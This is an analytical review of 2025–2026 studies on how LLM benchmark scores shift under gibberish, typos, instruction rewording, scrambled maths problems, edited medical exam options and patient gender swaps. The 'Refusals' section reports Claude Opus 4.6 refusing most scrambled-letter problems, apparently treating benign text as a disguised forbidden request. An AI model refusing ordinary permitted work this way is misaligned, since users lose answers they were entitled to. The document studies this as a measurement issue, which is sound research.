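Average accuracy hardly moved for the strongest models. GPT-5.5's changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four sets, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. A small example shows how much such an average can hide. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions alone and then again after some added text:

| | With added text: right | With added text: wrong | Total |
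|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Alone: wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times because five answers changed from right to wrong and five changed from wrong to right. Robust accuracy is therefore 75%, and the conditional failure rate is 5 in 80, or about 6%.

Without a no-edit control, though, a tester can't tell how many of the ten changes the added text caused.

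### Separating the gibberish from chance

Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times after gibberish, twice for each of the ten texts. If a model was right 18 times out of 20 alone and 8 times out of 20 after the gibberish, its shift on that question is −50 percentage points. Averaging the shifts over all questions gives the ordinary change in accuracy. Averaging them without their signs gives a measure they call instability, in which gains and losses don't cancel out.

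Chance alone produces some instability. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on that question will typically differ by about 12.5 points between one batch of 20 answers and the next. To estimate this effect, the researchers drew two simulated batches from the answers given without added text, treated one as if it had added text, and calculated the instability between them. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the measured instability. GPT-4.1's measured instability on MMLU-Pro was 6.5 points, of which 2.2 came from chance, leaving 4.3.

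They made the same correction to a second measure, a model's average loss on the tenth of questions where it lost the most. Picking the worst tenth of many noisy results exaggerates the loss. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth lost 36.8 points, but chance would have produced a loss of 10.6, leaving 26.2. As a check, the researchers used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This gave 29.0 points, with an interval from about 20 to 38.

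The table gives the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. The accuracies are in percent and the other columns in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
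| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Instability is the sum of the average gain and the average loss, while the change in accuracy is the gain minus the loss. The two columns therefore give both:

average gain = (instability + change) / 2

average loss = (instability − change) / 2

For GPT-4.1, the gain and the loss are each about 2.2 points, as if about two questions in every hundred had gone from always wrong to always right and two others the opposite way. For GPT-5.4, the gain is about 1.3 points and the loss about 3.4. Most questions barely changed, since the tenth with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses account for 88% of the combined gains and losses.

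Gains and losses do not always cancel out. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 points with an instability of 6.9, so nearly all the changes were losses. On GPQA, adding pages of random letters raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points, from 57.2%. Comparing average accuracy would have revealed both effects.

Instability may also miss some sensitivity, because it averages over the ten texts before comparing the result with accuracy without added text. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time without added text, always after five of the texts and never after the other five. Its shift on that question is zero, even though whether it answers correctly depends entirely on which text is added.

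### Which answers change

The questions on which gibberish lowered accuracy differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' shifts in accuracy was 0.00. If the gibberish made certain questions harder for every model, or if those questions were faulty, the shifts should have been correlated. But each model has its own fairly stable set of affected questions. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into two halves and calculated the shifts separately in each, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.73, too high for random noise. Ambiguity doesn't explain which questions are affected, since three other models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous were unrelated to GPT-5.4's shifts.

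Added text tended to shift accuracy more on questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others without it (a rank correlation of 0.21, where noise in the data would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43). This uncertainty did not predict whether the shift would be a gain or a loss.

One of GPT-5.4's failures suggests how small the difference between a right and a wrong response can be, because the added text affected only whether the model corrected its first answer. The question was 22 / 2 + 9, with ten options, and the model began with "A. 19" both with and without the gibberish. Without it, the model then calculated 11 + 9 = 20 in its explanation and switched to the option with 20. When the gibberish was added, the model stated in its explanation that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer.

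In these tests, the models answered without extended reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed. More reasoning made them steadier. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA that loss fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps little when the difficulty is recalling a fact. For GPT-5.4, even a low level of built-in reasoning greatly reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not further reduce the loss on the worst tenth.

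As few as ten tokens of gibberish (a token is a word or piece of a word) caused measurable shifts. GPT-5.4's worst losses kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. GPT-5.4's shifts after ten tokens correlated at 0.59 with its shifts after 100, but at only 0.08 with its shifts after 10,000. Testing with one short text therefore reveals little about which answers a long one would change.

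More natural material had similar effects, including random web pages, random real words and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 unrelated questions. The conversation caused the most instability. It is also closer to how people use chatbots and coding agents, which often work with long histories that have little to do with the next step.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made four kinds of edit to the questions themselves in six multiple-choice tests. They damaged the text by adding typos, deleting common words, inserting spaces, or splitting and merging words. They padded the question with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. They added material, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal. Finally, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows average accuracy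 in percent for six of the eight models in the main comparison.

| Model | Original | Typos | Random extra spaces | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 62.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
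| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

Typos lowered every model's average accuracy by 4 to 9 points, whereas most averages did not fall after the gibberish. The typos were heavy, since the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. Free paraphrasing made little difference to most models, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

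Three experts and a language model judged samples of the riskiest edits to check that they kept the answer. The language model flagged only 5 of 2,400 edited questions as having lost information needed for the answer. But an edit can keep all the information and still make a question harder to read, and nobody measured how people would score on the edited versions. People would probably also make more mistakes if half the words had typos.

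The largest loss in the table, Llama-3.1-8B's 22 points when quotation marks were added, may have little to do with understanding. The model scored 21.9%, slightly below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on these tests. When the prompt also included solved examples, adding quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below guessing. The scoring program reads the answer from a marked place in the response, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the required form.

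Ten edits as different as adding a persona, splitting a word and paraphrasing the question each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. Separate effects from such different edits would be this similar only by coincidence. The losses could instead come from a difference between runs, such as an unusually good run on the original questions. The researchers ran each version only once, and a second run on the unedited questions would have helped to show whether the edits caused the losses.

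The clearest case of an edit that was not harmless came from code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, damaging words in the questions lowered Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied words that had been split by spaces into its program and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right, but the program could not run. When a question contains code, inserting spaces into names changes the material the model has to work with.

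Reasoning step by step did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5 from word edits. On the three most damaging edits, its accuracy fell by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. By contrast, reasoning removed about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's instability when gibberish was added to the question. This may be because gibberish leaves the question intact, while typos and missing words damage the question itself.

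### Half of the variance

Romanou and colleagues report that wording can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. The variance here is that of the individual marks, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They divide it into two parts:

variance of all marks = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question

If a model's overall accuracy is a, the total is a(1 − a). The second part is the average of x(1 − x) across questions, where x is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly.

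In the earlier table of 100 questions, accuracy was 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The model got only one of the two versions right on ten questions. Each of those ten has a variance of 0.25 between versions, which averages to 0.025 over all 100 questions. Differences between versions therefore account for 0.025 / 0.16, or about 16% of the total variance.

At the same accuracy, this share would reach half if the average contribution were 0.08. That would happen if the model got half of the versions right on 32 questions, every version right on 64 and none right on the other 4. Here, "half of the variance" means that the model's answer depends on the version for about a third of the questions, not that half of its score is due to wording.

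The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because, with only one answer per version, random variation between answers counts as an effect of the wording. Adding more damaging edits would raise the share, which also includes every answer lost because a model stopped using the required format.

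They also found that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Chance could explain some of these changes, but padding with quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the ranking much more than spaces around punctuation did, which suggests at least some of the effect is real.

### Exactly eight words

An instruction can be reworded without changing its meaning or garbling its text. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for short answers with an exact number of words and varied only how they stated the requirement. The 100 tasks had targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and each model answered every version three times. A program counted the words. The table shows the share of answers with the right number of words, averaged over 11 models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

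| Instruction, for a target of eight | Correct length (%) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly 8 words | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than 8 words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than 8 words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than 8 | 28.9 |

Chance doesn't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. When the researchers later reran "Answer using exactly 8 words" for another comparison, the average was 49.2%, almost the same as before. The worst of the six wordings in that comparison, "Use no word count except 8", averaged 18.7%. Robust accuracy over those six wordings was therefore at most 18.7%, compared with a base accuracy of 49.2%.

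Negative phrasing alone does not explain the differences, because two of the three best instructions are also negative. Zhan and colleagues also tested positive instructions on nine models. A longer version of the standard instruction lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8" lowered it to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% those models scored with the last wording in the table. Only the three best instructions in the table contain the phrase "exactly 8 words". That phrase may be more common in training data, though the experiment did not test this.

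Five people rated what the instructions meant, and all five agreed that both the standard instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than 8 words" required exactly eight words. The models complied with the reworded instruction 12.2 points less often. A misunderstanding that people would share therefore can't explain the drop. However, the awkward sentence may still take more effort to interpret, and the researchers did not ask people to write the answers.

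The effect of the wording depended on the task, so no single phrasing is a safe choice for every test. When the models could use 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89.4% with the positive instruction and 80.6% with the one beginning "avoid". When they had to use a certain keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because they left the keyword out. When they had to produce data in a strict format, the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

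The wording also affected which model came first. Claude Opus 4.8 led with the standard instruction but came fifth with "Use no word count except 8", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led. Among pairs of models whose scores differed under both wordings, 24% changed order. A test that used only one of these instructions would measure a model's ability to count words together with its ability to handle that wording.

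### Competition problems in scrambled text

Stronger models might be less sensitive to the form of a question. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* with harder problems and much harsher edits. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, and altered the text in 13 ways. Some edits reversed the letters of each word or the order of the words. Others wrote the text in a zigzag across several lines, or mixed it letter by letter with the text of a second problem. The mildest edit inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives.

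A program could reverse every edit and recover the original problem. The instructions told the model exactly how the text had been altered, except for "not not", which needed no explanation. Not knowing the rule therefore couldn't explain a failure.

Over the 13 edits, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell far more for the open models, including by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the smaller Nemotron-7B. When two problems alternated letter by letter, Qwen3-30B solved none. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% when every other line ran right to left, but only 65% when the text ran down and up in columns. Qwen3-30B solved 16% in the first format and about 1% in the second.

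Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary text. They argue that their edits keep the difficulty constant, because a person with pen and paper could decode them. The mathematics is the same, but the model must also decode the text, and misreading one number can make the answer wrong even when the reasoning is correct. Language models also read text in chunks of several letters, which makes rearranging individual letters unusually hard for them. Asking the models only to restore the original text would have shown how often they failed before reaching the mathematics.

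Decoding the text also uses up tokens. The researchers limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as wrong. A model that used most of its tokens to restore the text could therefore fail a problem it would have solved with a higher limit.

To remove decoding from the task, they gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. Zhang and colleagues found similar instability after a conversation about unrelated questions, although in this test the model had to solve the earlier problems in the same response.

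### Refusals

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, about as much as Nemotron-7B's, but the two models failed in different ways. Claude refused to work on most of the problems with rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training leads it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to disguise a forbidden request, but they did not test this explanation.

Refusals need their own column because they can account for most of a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model solves 90% of the original problems, refuses 55% of the altered ones, and solves 85% of those it attempts. It then solves 0.45 × 0.85, or about 38%, of all the altered problems, a fall of 52 points. If it had still solved 90% of the problems it attempted, it would have solved 40.5% of all the altered ones. Refusals therefore account for 49.5 points of the fall, and lower accuracy on the attempted problems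 accounts for about 2.

A refusal counts as a failure in robust accuracy because the user did not get the right answer, but as evidence about the model's reasoning it is closer to a missing result. Excluding refusals could inflate the score, because the model may have refused the edits it would have handled worst. Test results should therefore include separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. The difference also matters to users, who know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

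### Consistency and accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that better models will close the gap. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, they argue that once a model has mastered a task, it answers consistently however the question is put. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered every example in 24 versions, which differed in wording, solved examples, temperature or random additions. They called a model consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed.

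A model that was one point more accurate was about one point more consistent, and differences in accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave 24 matching answers for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

The accuracy in this comparison is an average over all 24 versions, so a model that handled the standard wording well and the others badly would not count as having mastered the task. The result is therefore of little use to someone who knows only a model's score on the original questions, which is what most benchmarks report.

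Average accuracy must be extremely high to guarantee much consistency. A model that is right on 99% of all versions must get all 24 versions right on at least 76% of the questions, however its errors are spread. At 96% accuracy, that minimum falls to 4%. The film-review results are far above 4%, so average accuracy alone did not guarantee them.

They are also far above what unrelated errors would produce. A model with a 96% chance of being right on each version would get all 24 versions right for about 38% of the reviews (0.96²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate baselines of 33% to 54% for their models and treat the difference as evidence that robustness is more than a by-product of accuracy. But this baseline, like the formula for relative consistency, assumes that every question is equally hard. Ordinary differences in difficulty are enough to produce the observed consistency. If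 a model always gets 92 reviews out of 100 right and has an even chance on each version of the other 8, its accuracy is also 96%, but it will get all 24 versions right for about 92% of the reviews.

A similar calculation accounts for much of the straight-line relationship between accuracy and consistency. A model that always answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and picks at random each time on the rest, gets 70% right on average. Its 24 answers agree on about 60% of the questions, because 24 random picks almost never match. If it always answers 90% correctly, its accuracy is 92.5% and its consistency is about 90%. Models like this would show a near-perfect relationship between accuracy and consistency even if all 24 versions were identical. To show that mastery makes answers less sensitive to edits specifically, a study would have to compare the edited versions with 24 repetitions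 of a single version.

Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the relationship between accuracy and consistency, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. The results suggest that these models rarely did this, and that most of their errors were on questions where their answers were unsettled. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that added text mostly changes answers that a model was already unsure of.

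Accuracy still leaves large differences in robustness between models unexplained. On BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. GPT-5.4 was one point more accurate than GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, yet lost more than twice as much on its worst tenth after the gibberish was added. In *Brittlebench*, quotation marks lowered Qwen-8B's score by more than twice as many points as that of the less accurate Qwen-4B.

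Training that raises accuracy can make a model less steady. Zhang and colleagues compared a base version of Google's Gemma-4-12B with the version trained further to follow instructions. Accuracy on MMLU, an older set of academic questions, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the loss on the worst tenth after added text also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. They measured these shifts from the probability the model gave to the correct letter, so random variation between answers did not affect them.

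Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recommend that researchers put less effort into measuring robustness separately, since it should improve with accuracy, but they acknowledge that their results cover only light edits that keep the meaning. Accuracy is a less reliable sign of robustness when an edit changes the correct answer, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on CORE-100 showed.

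## Medical and other exam questions with an option or a patient detail changed

A tester can change one option in a multiple-choice question and leave the wording of the question the same. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth. If the tester replaces "Mercury" with "None of the other answers", the new option is correct because the closest planet is no longer listed.

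A model that has learned to link this question with the word "Mercury" can no longer find that word among the options. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed the edit as a general test of reasoning, because a program can make the substitution in any subject. The edit does not block every kind of recall, since a model that had memorised only the correct letter would still pass if the new option took the old one's place.

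### Sixty-eight medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a set drawn from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of each question and were told to reason step by step.

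| Model | Originals right (of 68) | Edited versions right (of 68) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The model names in the third, fourth and fifth rows may be in the wrong order. They follow the published table, but the article's text gives drops of 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The published confidence intervals also look wrong for a set of 68 questions, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, as if they came from a set of 74.

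Bedi and colleagues do not report how many questions each model got right in both versions. Each model's scores on the two versions limit its robust accuracy to between 76% and 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and between 24% and 43% for Llama.

The researchers argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on the original and changed questions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They take the drops in accuracy as a sign that models match familiar patterns. However, the task differs between the two versions, even though the medical facts are the same.

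### Sixteen models on general exams

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) reported their final results for 16 models in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, published in IEEE Access. They found that accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and that several widely used models did worse than chance. Their 2025 preprint has the same range and lists the individual scores.

The study used 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 university-entrance-level questions from UNED-Access 2024, which is unpublished. The models got no worked examples and no instruction to reason before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent on the English versions for seven of the models and the average for all 16.

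| Model | MMLU, originals | MMLU, edited | UNED, originals | UNED, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 52 | 26 |
| Average of 16 models | 66 | 30 | 69 | 36 |

The published falls are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. GPT-4o's MMLU score, for example, fell 26 points from 84%, which is a 31% fall. This measure can make weak models look robust. Llama-2-7B lost only 27.5% of its MMLU score, less than GPT-4o did, but it scored 29% on the edited questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest fall, 10%, on the English UNED questions, where its original score was an unusually low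 60%. On the Spanish originals it scored 77% and lost 16% of that.

Leaving aside Llama-2-7B's misleading figure, reasoning models lost the least accuracy in both studies. The newest models in either study date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall in today's models.

### Choosing and ruling out

Someone who knows that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun will notice that it is missing and choose "None of the other answers", but someone who is less sure has to rule out Venus, Mars and Earth. Suppose they have a 90% chance of rejecting each wrong option, and their errors are independent. They will then reject all three only 73% of the time. On the original question, the same person could have been unsure whether to rule out Venus and still picked Mercury as the more likely answer.

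Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate next step, so the correct option only has to be the best one on the list. If it is removed, the second-best option may be a reasonable choice. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from embryology. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind, and the correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" looks better than "None of the above", because an embryo is the previous stage.

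Tam and colleagues wrote rules to exclude such questions and had GPT-4o apply them to MMLU. On average across subjects, GPT-4o judged only about 60% of the questions suitable. This figure is rough, because GPT-4o agreed with a human on just 72% of a sample. But Sánchez Salido and her co-authors kept about 95% of MMLU, because their program mainly removed questions whose options already included something like "all of the above". Some of the falls in their table therefore probably come from edited questions with a debatable reference answer. The clinician's check makes this less of a problem for the 68 medical questions.

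Neither study compared the models with people. Bedi and colleagues' clinician judged the edits but did not take the test, and the 2025 preprint leaves a human comparison to future work. Research on student exams suggests that people would lose marks too. Tam and colleagues cite one experiment in which students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% when "None of the above" was correct. This is a relative loss of 32%, about the same as GPT-4o's on MMLU. The students answered different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but a drop of this size is not by itself evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

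Tam and colleagues also ran a control on 28 models. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, scores stayed close to the originals. When it replaced the right one, models lost 30% to 50% of their score, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. The phrase's presence alone therefore does not explain the drop, but a model that avoids choosing "None of the above" would produce the same pattern.

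Some models clearly avoid it. Random guessing would find the right option about a quarter of the time, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did so only 9% of the time on MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that this option is rarely correct. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they gave models questions with no valid option, some about medical decisions. Models with extra training to make them helpful often chose an invalid option instead of objecting.

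Avoidance can lead to plain mistakes, even when the model has the knowledge it needs. In one of Tam and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was asked which of four molecules are steroids. When the correct combination was missing from the options, it chose one that included DNA, which can't reasonably be considered the second-best answer. GPT-4o answered correctly when asked directly whether DNA is a steroid.

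The subjects where scores fell most fit the idea that ruling out options is the hard part. Models lost 66% of their score in business ethics, but only 18% in college mathematics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer before it looks at the options, and will then see that it is missing. In business ethics, it has to weigh the options against each other without a standard for how good an answer must be to count as correct.

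Memorization of particular questions seems to explain much less of the fall in scores. The 16 models lost an average of 57% of their score on the public MMLU questions and 50% on the unpublished ones. If the models had mostly been recalling answers from their training data, the fall on the unpublished set should have been small, although the two sets also differ in other ways. The 2025 preprint's averages show slightly smaller falls in each set's original language, although the preprint claims larger ones, which would be another sign of memorization. The 2026 summary calls the differences between languages minimal.

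Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, separated memory from recognition in newer models by removing all the answer options. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on four sets of medical questions. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free answer matched the reference. Some of the drop may be unfair to the models, because a free answer can be medically sound and still differ from the examiners' intended option.

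They then reversed the task, showing each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen some of the test before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. This evidence is indirect, because a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen or infer one it has not. It suggests that the options helped the models more than memory of the questions did.

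### Swapping a patient's gender

Other edits change a detail of the case and leave the options alone. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, which changed about as many of a model's answers as a paraphrase did (14.9% against 14.1%). They had first removed the questions in which gender matters clinically, so an ideal model would have changed none. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A similar model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference between the two edits was statistically significant for the larger model, but it amounts to only about 13 of 919 answers.

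Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a change in wording can alter an answer by itself. The gender swap therefore has to be compared with a paraphrase, which changes the wording but keeps the facts the same. Yang and colleagues liken the paraphrase to a placebo, the dummy pill that some patients in a drug trial receive because taking any pill may have an effect.

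Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases in which gender should not matter, and its answers differ from the original ones as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Second version of the case | Answers that differ |
|---|---|
| Same text again (no-edit control) | 70 |
| One sentence paraphrased | 110 |
| Gender swapped | 120 |

The gender swap changes 12% of the model's answers, but a paraphrase of the same length changes 11%, so only 1 point could be due to gender. A tester who ran only the swap would attribute all 12% to gender, and one who subtracted only the 7% that change without any edit would attribute 5 points to it.

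Even that one-point difference may be due to chance. If 60 answers changed after both edits, then 60 changed only after the gender swap and 50 only after the paraphrase. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.11 − 0.01²) / √1,000, or about 1 point, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3 points. The tester therefore cannot claim an effect of gender or rule out a small one.

Counting changed answers can also hide a bias, because the count ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose all 1,000 patients were originally men, and the question is whether to order a scan. After the paraphrase, 55 answers change from scan to no scan and 55 change the other way, so the number of scans stays the same. After the gender swap, 90 change from scan to no scan and 30 change the other way, so women get 60 fewer scans than men with the same symptoms. The two edits change a similar number of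 answers, 110 and 120, but only the gender swap puts women at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues found a real example of this outside medicine. They asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. The model usually gave its answer such a high probability that this shift rarely changed it, so a tester who counted changed answers would have seen almost no bias. The hate-speech study avoided this problem by comparing error rates for seven groups in otherwise identical sentences, which shows the direction of a difference.

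Earlier evidence of bias in medical answers looks weaker when paraphrasing is used as a baseline. MedPerturb, which introduced a set of patient descriptions, reported that changes of gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two Llama models mentioned earlier, only five of 120 comparisons with a paraphrase were significant. All five were for adding colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender. They also repeated a study of pain treatment for patients of different races and genders. It showed five significant effects, and for four of them paraphrasing also produced a corresponding significant effect.

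These results do not show that the models are unbiased. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 patients, and on one of the three questions the smaller model answered yes for 99 of them, which leaves little room for answers to change.

Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline that added one irrelevant sentence, about a family member coming to the appointment, and did not match the other edits in length. Compared with this baseline, expressions of uncertainty and colourful language seemed to have large effects, probably in part because those edits change far more words.

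### Prefixes without a baseline

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. In one experiment, they added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each case, using six combinations of race and sex. The model's answer differed from its answer without the added phrase in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

The researchers did not compare this with a paraphrase. They also sampled the medical answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds considerable randomness, so some answers would have changed even without a prefix. They collected ten repeated answers to each question, which could have shown how many change by chance, but they do not report that comparison.

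Some prefixes contradicted the case. One edited question begins with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman", and the rest of the text describes the woman's double vision. If a model's answer to this question changes, the garbled text may be the cause, rather than the patient's race or sex. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and describe their evaluation as a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

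An automated classification labelled 47 of 68 changed answers from MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, as shifts towards more aggressive care. None of these medical studies observed patients being treated, or doctors deciding whether to follow a model's advice. Exam questions supply the relevant findings and usually a list of options, whereas a doctor has to find out what is wrong by asking, examining and ordering tests. Bedi and colleagues wrote that a system whose accuracy fell from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinical settings. Their worry is reasonable, but doctors don't diagnose patients from a list that includes "None of the other answers", and the size of the fall on an exam does not predict how many patients would be harmed.

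### Asking models to write the edit

In the other part of their study, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked each model to edit the cases itself, making the smallest realistic change that would make a different option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. The edit counted as valid if the new answer was the intended one and automated checks found the change plausible and small.

One valid edit changed a question about a patient's first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The question gives a volume of 60 millilitres per kilogram of body weight and a target of 0.5 units per millilitre, so a 50-kilogram patient needs 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. To make 3,000 units the correct answer, MedGemma doubled the patient's weight to 100 kilograms.

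Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid.

| Model | Accuracy on exam questions (%) | Valid edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0 | 18.0 |

MedGemma wrote 95 of the valid edits, and the other five models together succeeded in 18% of their attempts. In 385 of the 672 failures, the edit did not change the correct answer to the intended one. For instance, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman, which has no bearing on the tissue finding the question asks about. Another 175 edits changed too much of the case, 104 merely stated the intended answer, and 8 were unreadable.

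The task was sometimes close to impossible. The researchers always took the first option that differed from the model's original answer as the new target, whether or not a small change to the question could make that option correct. Another option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be correct only for a patient weighing one kilogram. They did this even when the model's original answer was wrong. OpenBioLLM got 45% of the questions wrong, so its target will sometimes have been the option that was already correct.

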